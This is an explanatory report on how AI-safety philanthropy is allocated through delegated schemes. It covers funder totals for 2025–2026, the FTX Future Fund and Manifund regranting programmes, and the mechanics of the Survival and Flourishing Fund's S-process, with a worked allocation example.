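# Regranting and the S-process: what is known about delegated funding decisions in AI safety

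## Who decides on AI safety grants, and what "a wider range" could mean

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. The companies that build AI do some of this work, and governments fund some of it. Much of the rest is done by nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers, who rely largely on philanthropy. Most of that philanthropic money passes through central funders, which are foundations or funds whose own staff or committee decides on grants. Some donors prefer a delegated scheme, in which several outside individuals decide, or largely decide, where the money goes. One hope is that people with different contacts and opinions will find and fund work that a single staff would miss.

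### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest central funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. For 2025, its public database shows 189 grants worth $324.3m from its main AI fund and 43 worth $85.0m from a second fund for global catastrophic risks, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's donors. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, with more than $1bn likely in 2026, including $352m in August.

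The table gives Manifund's rough figures for ten of the thirteen funders in its digest. Several are estimates, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Staff, mostly as advisers to large donors |
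| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Outside recommenders, then the donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | A very small staff under its founder |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Staff, through calls for proposals |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Regrantors and individual donors |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Fund managers; since August 2026 one full-time head |
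| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | Evaluators whom donors choose to follow, or the donors |

The 2025 figures for all thirteen funders total about $570m, of which Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 72 per cent. SFF and Manifund, the two delegated schemes running that year, moved about $41m, or 7 per cent. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme, should help raise the delegated total to about $117m in 2026, but the central funders are growing just as fast, so the delegated share stays near 6 per cent. These shares somewhat overstate delegated funding, because Manifund's figures include every donation on its platform, not only those made by its regrantors.

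Delegated schemes distribute a small share of the money but make a large share of the funding decisions. In 2025, SFF recommended 88 grants and Manifund's users funded 144 projects. Together that is 232, the same as the number of grants in Coefficient Giving's database for that year. The average Coefficient Giving grant was about $1.8m, compared with $390,000 at SFF and $41,000 per project on Manifund. Any claim about the breadth of delegated schemes will therefore look stronger when measured by recipients than by dollars.

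The Long-Term Future Fund also used to make small grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, and gave $5m to $6m a year through 2024. It made only 20 grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has since taken on this role, making 1,276 grants worth $9.15m by November 2026, nearly all of them that year.

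Who owns the money and who decides on it are separate matters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2.01m in its first round, at the end of 2019 (*SFF Grant & Application Announcements*). Its main 2026 round recommended $63.13m, of which $29.03m came from Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving, and the rest from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and SFF's long-standing main donor. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suspects that both men's fortunes depend heavily on AI (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026). If so, a crash in AI valuations would hit central and delegated giving together.

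More money is probably coming, but there are too few people to vet the grants. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker there would likely direct more than $30m in their first year. At that pace, a grantmaker who divided their time in proportion to grant size would spend about two hours on a $30,000 request, which is little time to assess an applicant they don't know.

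### From one staff to many donors

Funding arrangements differ in how much of the decision a single organisation keeps. Coefficient Giving is at the centralised end, because it hires the staff who make the decisions and sets the strategy they work to. Its staff find most grants through their own research, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Centralised decisions can still be quick. The staff approved $10m for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. They can also involve many people. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams, far more than the twelve outsiders who advised SFF in 2025.

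A committee spreads the decision a little further, among fund managers who must decide jointly. In an early round of the Long-Term Future Fund, the managers allocated $923,150 by combining independent voting with consensus discussion (*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, 2019). A project with one keen supporter and several doubters can easily be rejected under such a rule.

The S-process (short for "simulation process"), used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), sits near the middle. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each recommender states how much good further money would do for each applicant, and the donor states how far to defer to each recommender. In 2025, the main track had six recommenders, and separate freedom and fairness panels had three more each. The recommenders did not have to agree, and Tallinn made the final decision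 and could adjust the amounts. The donors' control was also visible in October 2026, when SFF withdrew an already announced recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

Under regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who can approve grants alone, subject to a light check. On Manifund, for example, Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, and Manifund's page for the project lists no other contributor. SFF similarly gives about 40 trusted people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for "speculation grants", which are fast early payments that also admit the applicant to the S-process.

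Funding decisions are most decentralized when individual donors spend their own money. They don't need anyone's approval, and Manifund lets them give directly to any project on its site.

Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026 with software descended from the S-process, covers much of this range. It says donors can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects themselves, and that donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their giving in that round. Some invited grantors can also make grants immediately on their own judgement. The evaluators include Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who were both SFF recommenders in 2025. Two schemes with many deciders may therefore draw on much the same group of people, so the number of deciders is a poor guide to how independent their opinions are.

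### The three main schemes

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran a regranting programme in 2022 and kept its regrantors' identities private. The programme ended when the exchange collapsed that November.

Manifund has run a public regranting program since 2023, in which named regrantors make independent decisions. It lists their grants on its website, and money can reach a project within days.

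SFF has used the S-process since 2019, with recommenders who change from round to round. Software calculates grant amounts from the recommenders' valuations and how much the donors trust each recommender.

In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) senses a return to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 and asks what went wrong the first time. Chen replied that the major errors were errors of omission, and said he was unsure whether secrecy about the regrantors had worked.

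### What would count as a wider range

An agenda is a line of work with its own idea of what the problem is and how to solve it. Interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained model to learn how it produces its outputs, while agent foundations researchers look for a mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. An agenda differs from an organisation, since fifty new groups may all work on interpretability and one institute may house several agendas. It is also narrower than a cause, such as AI or biosecurity, which received about 86 per cent and 7 per cent of SFF's 2025 money, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. In 2026 SFF added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, expressly to diversify the organisations it funds. Those rounds widen the range of causes SFF funds but do not by themselves bring a new idea into AI safety.

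Judging what a delegated scheme achieved also requires estimating what would have happened to a project without the scheme's funding. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, secured more than $30m in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, SFF and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). SFF recommended $919,000, of which $719,000 was a pledge to match other people's donations. Without SFF, FAR.AI would very probably have continued with nearly the same plans. Becker's $150,000 grant to Lyptus Research may have mattered much more because it was bridge funding for a young group, but the grant alone cannot show whether another donor would have stepped in.

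With those two ideas in hand, "widening the range" can mean at least four things, and a scheme may achieve one without the others.

The most modest meaning is discovery, where the scheme funds recipients the central funder did not know of. Imagine a doctoral student in Brazil who wants $30,000 to apply a well-known interpretability method to speech models. Nobody at Coefficient Giving has heard of her, but a regrantor who once examined her work funds the project within a week. This is useful, but it involves no difference of opinion, because Coefficient Giving's staff already fund and like similar work and would have approved the proposal if they had read it. Evidence for discovery depends on who knew of the recipient first, which grant dates can suggest but not prove.

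A stronger claim is disagreement, where the delegated scheme funds a recipient the central funder knows and would have refused. Grant databases list approvals, so evidence of refusals must come mostly from applicants or funders' explanations. Refusals are also hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down even good proposals to protect its largest bets, and it names staff time as its main constraint, so some applicants will fail for reasons unrelated to their agenda. Others may be ineligible under a rule such as a bar on grants to individuals. Only a refusal on the merits of the idea shows that the delegated scheme brought in a different judgement.

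A third meaning is balance, or a more even spread of money across agendas. One measure is the "effective number" of agendas, 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²), where each s is one agenda's share of all the money. Three agendas with equal shares give exactly 3. If central funders split $100m into $70m, $20m and $10m, the effective number is about 1.85. If a delegated scheme then adds $7m, roughly its real proportion in 2025, and puts all of it into the smallest agenda, the number rises to about 2.05. If its regrantors copy the existing split, the number stays the same. The Brazilian student's grant would make the balance slightly worse, assuming interpretability is the $70m agenda, so a scheme can discover many people and still make the spread of money less even. Measuring balance also requires nearly complete grant lists, which are lacking. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's database omitted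 the funder's largest AI safety grant, $160m for the new research organisation Resolution.

The last meaning is survival, where an agenda still exists years later because early money supported it when nobody else would. This may be the most valuable effect a small scheme could have, since $80,000 at the right moment may decide whether two researchers stay in the field. It is also the hardest to establish. If those researchers later win $2m from a central funder, the early grant may have saved their agenda, or they may have been good enough to find support anyway. The later grant also makes the scheme's list of recipients look more like the central funder's, so someone who simply compares the two lists can mistake a success at keeping an agenda alive for a failure to fund anything different.

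## How regranting works

A donor gives money to a charity or foundation, which assigns the regrantor a budget. The regrantor usually doesn't handle the money, but tells the organisation whom to pay and why. Staff there check the proposal for legal problems or possible harm, then send the money. They normally leave the regrantor to judge whether the grant is the best use of the funds. The FTX Future Fund and Manifund both worked this way, but they made different choices about secrecy, pay and where the money came from.

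### The FTX Future Fund, 2022

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and spent its first months comparing regranting with an open call for applications and with grants that its own staff found. According to its June update (FTX Future Fund, 2022), the regranting pilot began with 20 people in late February. In early April the staff expanded it to more than 100 regrantors and set aside over $100m for a trial lasting until the end of September.

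Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more near the low end. The Fund wanted people whose contacts and local knowledge would lead them to projects its staff had not heard of. Its update describes the regrantors only as "interesting, ambitious, and altruistic people".

Regrantors who found a promising project submitted a recommendation. The staff screened it mainly for downsides, conflicts of interest and "community effects", presumably harm to the effective altruism community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. In one case a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The staff approved the recommendation within 24 hours. Leach, who also had a pending offer from a law firm, chose the policy work and received a grant of $175,000.

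Although the check was light, staff could still veto a proposal. They found few proposals harmful, but acknowledged that they might have rejected some worthwhile ones because they were unsure about the risks. Such caution probably has the most effect on unfamiliar projects, which are the ones a delegated scheme is meant to find.

More than 50 other people, whom the Fund called "grant recommenders", could recommend grants but had no budget. Their role was unrelated to that of the recommenders in SFF's S-process. They filled in a short form, and the staff gave their opinion some weight but promised no particular sum. The Fund assigned people to the different versions of the program partly at random. A commenter on the update pointed out that random assignment could help show which kinds of grantmaker chose well, if someone assessed the projects a few years later. The Fund planned a systematic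 review for October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed.

The Fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were. Part of the payment depended on whether the Fund itself later financed the projects they had started, so regrantors earned more when the central staff came to agree with them. Regrantors who made good grants could also receive a larger budget.

By mid-June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while some of the most active had spent their whole budgets and received more money. Together they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31m. Manifund later wrote that the programme distributed about $100m over its six months. The Fund had set aside roughly the same amount, so this figure may describe the budget rather than the payments.

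Commenters on the June update gave practical reasons for keeping regrantors' names secret. They argued that a public list would flood regrantors with requests and let applicants tailor proposals to one person's known tastes. One added that regrantors might suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money, but conceded that secrecy made favouritism harder to detect. This commenter also noted that the open call had given people without the right contacts another way to seek funding. The Fund had no plans to repeat the open call in the following couple of months.

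Secrecy did not entirely remove the social pressure. In 2026, Young recalled hearing that some groups of friends performed for regrantors, as well as at least one story of a regrantor who funded people they found attractive. These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that at least some people knew who had a budget.

### What the bankruptcy did to grantees

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 ended the programme, and some grantees lost support they had been counting on. Open Philanthropy invited applications from these grantees and recommended a total of $753,162 for the career transitions of individuals. It recorded its help for affected organisations separately. The $753,162 covers Future Fund grantees in general, so it does not show how many had received their money through a regrantor.

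Other grantees faced demands to return money they had already received. In a bankruptcy, the creditors' representatives can try to recover gifts the company made before it failed, which is called clawback. FTX's lawyers pursued the largest charitable donations first and collected about $70m from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. They concluded the smallest donations were not worth pursuing, but many people with grants below $50,000 still received letters.

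Manifund is among the organisations still in dispute. It grew out of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company that had received a $1m investment through a Future Fund regrantor. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reports that FTX sued Manifold Markets in 2024 for $508,000, most of it a grant to set up a charitable arm. In July 2025 FTX added that charity, now Manifund, to the suit and raised the claim to at least $1,508,000, an increase equal to the regrantor's investment. The case was unresolved in September 2026, when Manifund announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm and served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, Chen and Carol (2026) acknowledged that some donors and partners might now hesitate to work with the organisation.

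The Future Fund had given regranting budgets to more than 100 people, but all the money came from one source, so having many regrantors did not protect grantees when that source failed.

### Manifund since 2023

Chen says the Future Fund directly inspired much of Manifund's work. When Manifund launched its own programme in 2023, it kept the personal budgets but made the grants public and invited anyone to contribute money.

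As Manifund described the process at the launch, a donor gives to Manifund's registered charity and divides the money among regrantors of their choice. A regrantor picks a project, usually after talking to the recipient, and writes an explanation. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. If it is, they credit the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws the money. Manifund expected this to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. Applicants who do not know a regrantor can post a proposal on the site and wait for one to notice it.

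The first cohort had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. An anonymous donor gave $1.5m of the roughly $2m available, and funders associated with effective altruism gave smaller amounts. Regrantors worked as volunteers. Chen said he had considered paying them by the grant, by the hour or by commission, but suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad. He decided to launch first and reconsider pay later.

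Each grant has a public page with the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the reasons. This publicity has drawbacks for recipients. One early commenter thought a grant for medical expenses should have stayed private, and another noted that the risk is greater for people with unusual names, because a search will easily find their grants. Manifund responded by sending sensitive requests to other funders, so its public programme excludes some kinds of project from the start.

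Publishing the list of regrantors, which the Future Fund did not do, also let outsiders criticise Manifund's choices. The 2023 cohort included Chen and his wife, Rachel Weinberg, who worked at Manifund, with budgets of $50,000 each. A commenter objected that Weinberg had little experience and that the arrangement looked like a favour. Chen replied that the two of them needed real budgets to test the site they were building, and that $10,000, which some had suggested, would cover only about one grant.

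By 2025 Manifund was more explicit about whom it wanted as regrantors. It looked for people who had good taste in projects and people, and at least five hours a month to spend on the work. It also wanted regrantors from different places, fields and kinds of organisation. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers because it thought they could get such projects funded anyway.

It had raised $2.25m when it announced the first ten regrantors, each with at least $100,000. That is well below the budgets SFF gives for speculation grants. The ten came from:

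- Google DeepMind, the AI company (Neel Nanda)
- Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour or abilities (Marius Hobbhahn and Joel Becker)
- the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Thomas Larsen)
- the SL5 Task Force, which works on security for AI developers (Lisa Thiergart)
- Constellation, a research centre (Lauren Mangla)
- Arb, a research consultancy (Gavin Leech)
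- Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work (Tamay Besiroglu)
- Longview Philanthropy, a central funder (Aidan O'Gara)
- independent research (Richard Ngo)

O'Gara was an exception to the rule about professional grantmakers. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, and Manifund thought he could use a personal budget for small grants or for ones Longview would not want to endorse publicly.

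These regrantors have varied employers, but most already worked in AI safety. Several, including Besiroglu, Thiergart and Hobbhahn, had also represented organisations funded by earlier Manifund regrantors. Manifund saw choosing them as a way to reward good work with more influence. But drawing some of its regrantors from the group it has already supported may limit their contacts outside that group.

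Manifund encouraged regrantors to make local, small and fast grants. By local, it meant grants to people in the regrantor's own network whom larger funders such as Open Philanthropy do not know about. An organisation that has already raised $1m or more is usually a poor fit, since it should be able to approach those funders itself. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and earlier regrantor, had given money to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers. Manifund said it would have been more excited by grants to the people he mentored there. An urgent grant can reach the recipient's bank account in less than a week.

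This guidance is mainly meant to help regrantors discover projects, but it also allows them to disagree with other funders. Manifund told them not to worry too much about what Open Philanthropy knew, because that funder might decline a good project for reputational reasons or just be wrong.

Regrantors were free to ignore the advice, and some did. Hobbhahn explains in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of the programme's grants, that he had meant to support individuals studying deceptive AI systems. But he gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum and a conference venue. Larsen also gave to Lightcone and disclosed a conflict of interest in his explanation.

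The written reasons vary in length. Ngo wrote a single sentence to justify a $100,000 grant to Apart Research, which runs research events for newcomers to AI safety. It shows what he valued, but not how he compared Apart with other uses of the money.

As at the Future Fund, some people with budgets did not use them. None of the 146 grants recorded for the 2025 cycle, which ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026, is from Thiergart, O'Gara or Besiroglu. Some regrantors in the record were not among the first ten, including Hubinger's colleague Ethan Perez and MATS chief executive Ryan Kidd. Regrantors spent $2.0m of a $2.1m budget in that cycle.

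### Changes in 2026

For its next round, Manifund sought at least $2m and hoped for $5m. With $2m, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each, and more to those who did well. With $5m, it proposed giving $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 more. Those starting budgets total $4m, leaving up to $1m for top-ups and costs. Manifund asks donors to add 5 per cent for its own operations.

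In a later post, Manifund suggested spreading even the smaller sum more widely. It named 34 people it would like to appoint and said that, with $2m, it would love to give each of them $50,000. Not everyone on the list had agreed to take part. The list included more people from policy and advocacy, because earlier regrants had leaned towards technical research. It also included Leopold Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit, who had both worked at the Future Fund.

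| | Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, 2023 | Manifund, 2025 | Manifund, 2026 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | Over 100 | 14 | 10 at first, later 13 | 10 to 35 |
| Starting budget each | $100,000 to a few million | $50,000 to $400,000 | $100,000 or more | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Money available | Over $100m | About $2m | $2.25m | $2m to $5m sought |
| Regrantors' names | Private | Public | Public | Public |

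Manifund also relaxed its rule about professional grantmakers and now wanted to invite staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, who sometimes find projects that are too small or too strange for their employers. These staff could fund projects that a central funder had refused, but they would not be new decision-makers, since they already work for central funders.

The larger change was that Manifund asked regrantors who worked at AI companies to pay for part of their own budgets. It had tried this arrangement with a small-grants programme run by the researcher Leo Gao. Employees of AI companies had made many of Manifund's favourite past grants, but their wealth was mostly in shares they could not easily sell, which was now starting to change. Of the six company employees on Manifund's list, five worked at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

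People with at least $50,000 to give could become "self-funded regrantors", who supply the whole budget themselves. Manifund offered to handle the paperwork that makes small grants awkward for private donors. Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, accounts that mostly pay only registered charities, so an independent researcher who wants this money has to find a charity willing to receive it on their behalf. Manifund fills that role, gets the agreements signed and makes the transfers.

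Manifund can also arrange loans to companies and investments in them. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, used it for a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch and for investments of $400,000 and $350,000 in two other organisations. If a loan is repaid or an investment pays off, the money normally goes back to the regrantor's Manifund account.

Self-funded regranting is not really delegation, because the donors decide where their own money goes. It may still add new judgement to the field, especially if these donors would otherwise have given to a large fund. But its growth would be weak evidence that donors are more willing to trust other people with their money.

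It is unclear how much Manifund raised for the new round. Its funder digest reports $7.05m in donations to about 167 projects across the whole platform by 1 November 2026, but gives no separate figure for the regranting round and doesn't list its members. In April Manifund also launched a related scheme, the $500,000 Falcon Fund, led by Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor since 2023. It mainly offers grants of $25,000 to $150,000, with decisions in about a week, and had given $140,000 to five projects by late September.

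### Delegating through another organisation

A central funder can also give money to a second organisation and let it choose the recipients. The Future Fund gave Longview $15m for this purpose in 2022 and called it another experiment with regranting. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12m to make grants to academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, FAR.AI had little capacity to evaluate applications, so it considered only researchers nominated by established experts. Recipients included academics at Berkeley and ETH Zurich working on the security of AI models and on ways to explain the decisions of superhuman systems.

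FAR.AI's nominators had about as much power as the Future Fund's grant recommenders. They could bring a researcher to the funder's attention, but they had no budget to support someone the funder doubted. In this kind of arrangement, nominators can find people the central funder has never met, but a single organisation's staff still make the final decision.

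## How the S-process turns opinions into grants

Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process have more power than FAR.AI's nominators but less freedom than regrantors. SFF's software turns the recommenders' valuations of applicants into grants. The donor can vary each recommender's share of the money and see how every grant would change, which is why the S-process has "simulation" in its full name.

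*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) describes the recommenders' job as judging applicants by the donor's goals. Tallinn publishes guidance on those goals and chooses the recommenders. In 2021 he chose them partly at random, while looking for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning people. Recommenders can therefore disagree much more about which projects would work than about what the money is for.

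### Curves and turns

A marginal value curve shows how much good a recommender thinks each further dollar would do for one applicant. In 2021, recommenders set the curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the total at which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between those points. If the line is straight, the value of the next dollar is

v(x) = a × (1 − x / b)

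where x is the amount the applicant has received so far, a is the value of the first dollar, and b is the total at which the value reaches zero.

The donor draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much the donor would value letting that person direct another dollar. The software then hands out the money in steps of $1,000:

1. It finds the recommender whose next $1,000 the donor values most.
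2. It gives that $1,000 to the applicant for whom this recommender's curve is currently highest.
3. It moves the recommender and the applicant along their curves and starts again, until the money runs out.

If the donor trusts everyone equally, the recommenders take turns. Otherwise, some direct more money than others. In the second round of 2021, the most influential recommender directed about twice as much as the least.

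An applicant's position on the curve depends on how much all the recommenders have given it. Once two recommenders have put $200,000 into a lab, a third has to judge what the next dollar would achieve. But the software never compares one recommender's numbers with another's, so a recommender who scores every applicant twice as high as a colleague does gains no influence.

Under the three-number curve, applicants could get more money by asking for more. Suppose a recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 10 and has better uses for the money once the value falls below 5. If the applicant can use at most $100,000, a straight line reaches 5 at $50,000, and the grant stops there. If the applicant can make a case for $500,000, the same recommender gives $250,000. Zvi reports that by 2024 recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces. They could give an applicant's first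 $100,000 high priority and anything beyond that little or none, so a small group could get its full budget without inventing expansion plans.

Some projects still fit the curves badly. The software does not allow a curve to rise, so a recommender cannot show that the first $50,000 is worthless unless another $150,000 follows. This is roughly the case for a researcher who needs a full salary before leaving a job. The recommender can draw a flat line at the average value, but the software may still fund only part of the amount.

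Recommenders revise their curves as they talk to each other. In 2024 they met three or four times, for three hours each time. They choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person can back as many as they like, and the software shows where their opinions differ most. An unusual project can gain a second supporter through these discussions or lose its only one.

### A worked example

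Suppose a donor lets three recommenders direct $100,000 each. The two applicants are a large machine-learning lab called M and a small theory group called T.

R1 and R2 both value M's first dollar at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling in a straight line to 0 at $400,000, and they see no value in T. R3 values T's first dollar at 10, falling to 0 at $200,000, and M's first dollar at 4, falling to 0 at $400,000.

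| Rule | M receives | T receives |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Averaging the three curves | about $264,000 | about $36,000 |
| Majority vote on each $1,000 | $300,000 | nothing |

Under turn-taking, R1 and R2 put all their money into M. R3 starts with T and still values the next dollar to T at 5 after T has received $100,000. R3 never values a dollar to M at more than 4, so all of R3's money goes to T.

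Averaging gives M a first-dollar value of (10 + 10 + 4) / 3 = 8 and T a value of 10 / 3, or about 3.33. The first $233,000 all goes to M, because only then does the value of M's next dollar fall to 3.33. The last $67,000 goes to both, in amounts that keep their next dollars equally valuable. With m and t as the two grants in thousands of dollars, the final split solves

8 × (1 − m / 400) = 3.33 × (1 − t / 200), with m + t = 300.

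This gives m ≈ 264 and t ≈ 36. Under a majority vote, R1 and R2 outvote R3 every time, and they still see some value in funding M at $300,000.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If R3 tripled every score, T's grant under a plain average would rise from $36,000 to about $96,000. Under turn-taking, tripling the scores would change nothing, because R3's scores only determine how R3's own share is spent.

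Turn-taking also has a less obvious effect, which is that other people's support for a popular lab lets a recommender with unusual tastes spend more on an unpopular group. If R3 were the only recommender and had plenty of money, R3 would give $120,000 to T, the unpopular group. At that point T's next dollar would be worth 4, the same as the first dollar to M, the popular lab, and R3 would start funding M as well. With R1 and R2 on the panel, M already has $200,000 and its next dollar is worth only 2 to R3, so R3 would keep funding T up to $160,000 if R3 had more money.

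If a copy of R1 replaces R3, nobody on the panel values T, so T gets nothing under any of these rules. The S-process can protect a minority opinion only if someone on the panel holds it, so the choice of recommenders matters at least as much as the algorithm.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the S-process as favouring projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like. This is close to a champion rule, under which one enthusiast can get a project funded whatever the others think. But the champion still needs a share of the money and has to rank the project high enough to fund it before that share runs out. SFF has also added features to the basic algorithm, some of which counteract this preference for projects with a champion.

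### Getting into a round

An application normally reaches the recommenders only if it already has a speculation grant. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the "speculators" who make these grants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the first speculators, announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he had $200,000 to direct to charities more or less as he saw fit. The scheme's combined budget has since grown from $4m to about $20m, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

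In 2024 an applicant needed at least $10,000 in speculation grants to qualify automatically for evaluation by the recommenders. Recommenders can add an application that has no speculation grant, but they rarely do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. This figure doesn't show what share of all applicants received a speculation grant, because nearly everyone who failed to get one was never evaluated.

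At this stage an applicant needs only one supporter among about 40 speculators, which should help unusual projects. An applicant whose work appeals to none of them is in the same position as T without R3, however generous the later rules are. The speculators also overlap with the recommenders: five of the 18 speculators SFF names were recommenders in 2025.

Speculation grants count towards the final grant. SFF subtracts them from the amount the round recommends and pays the difference, so an applicant with a $50,000 speculation grant and a $120,000 recommendation gets another $70,000. If the recommendation is smaller than the speculation grant, the applicant keeps the speculation grant and gets nothing more. This lets speculators support projects that the recommenders barely want. In 2024, a group at the Australian National University kept $480,000 in speculation grants although the round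 recommended only $32,000.

Grants like that can reduce a speculator's influence later, because SFF adjusts each speculator's budget according to how the recommenders value the grants, an arrangement it calls "impact futures". In SFF's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving her with $150,000. The next round's recommenders judge the grant to be as valuable as $33,000 would be if every dollar were worth as much as the round's best first dollar. Tallinn has chosen to pay back three times the value of all speculation grants measured this way, so Alice gets $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If the recommenders had valued her grant at $10,000, she would have got back $30,000 and ended up with less than she started with. If Alice is also a recommender, the software ignores her own scores when it values her grant.

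Speculators choose what to fund before they know who the recommenders will be, so the safest way to keep their budget is to fund projects that most plausible recommenders would like. This discourages grants that would appeal to only a few of them. SFF says speculators may spend on things the S-process is unlikely to value, but those who do so regularly can expect to have less to spend in future.

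### Tracks and the average recommender

In 2024 SFF first split its recommenders into main, freedom and fairness tracks. The freedom track focuses on preventing concentrations of authority and using AI to strengthen human freedom, and the fairness track focuses on using AI to empower people who have little power. Applicants can flag their work for either track, but recommenders on every track can fund any eligible application.

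The tracks make it more likely that a panel includes someone like R3. Three recommenders concerned with fairness can offer judgements that six generalists might not. In 2025, for example, a responsible AI lab at Cornell University received $170,000, all of it from the fairness track. Separate meetings may also protect differences of opinion, since members of a small track are under less pressure to agree with everyone else. Zvi, who was on the freedom track, saw it as a drawback that he could compare notes with only two other recommenders.

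A place on a track does not guarantee a set sum. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2m to $4m each in 2025, but the freedom recommenders directed $13.99m and the fairness recommenders $1.8m. More than half of the round's money, $18.91m, went to applications flagged for neither topic. SFF acknowledged that recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the tracks meant less than intended. In practice, the freedom track gave three more people a large say over the general pool.

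In the same year, SFF also introduced the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of the real recommenders' curves. It has its own share of the money, about 9 per cent of the total recommended in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025. SFF weights the average so that each real recommender has equal influence, which should prevent recommenders from gaining influence by tripling their scores, as they could in a plain average.

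The average recommender behaves like the second row of the table, so it usually favours the majority's choice. Suppose R1, R2 and R3 each get $90,000 in the example and the average recommender gets the remaining $30,000. The average curve for M is still higher than the one for T after M has received $210,000, so all $30,000 goes to M. T ends up with $90,000 instead of $100,000. A theory group with one strong supporter therefore loses a little, but far less than it would if SFF averaged everything.

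The average recommender can also add grants for applicants that several people mildly support, rather than for one person's neglected favourites. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), History Lab, Pour Demain and The Future Society got money from the average recommender and from none of the three tracks, so turn-taking alone would not have funded them.

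Including an average recommender also makes every score affect the outcome. In pure turn-taking, a recommender can give a low-priority applicant a rough score, because that applicant will never be anyone's best remaining use of money. Once the average is included, a zero from someone who barely read the application lowers the applicant's chances. This probably hurts hard-to-explain research more than work whose value is obvious from a summary.

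### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some or all of their funding as a matching pledge, under which SFF matches outside donations at an agreed rate up to a fixed amount. To claim a full $100,000 pledge, an applicant must raise $100,000 elsewhere at a rate of 1, or $200,000 at a rate of 0.5. Pledges made up about $9.7m of the $34.3m recommended in 2025.

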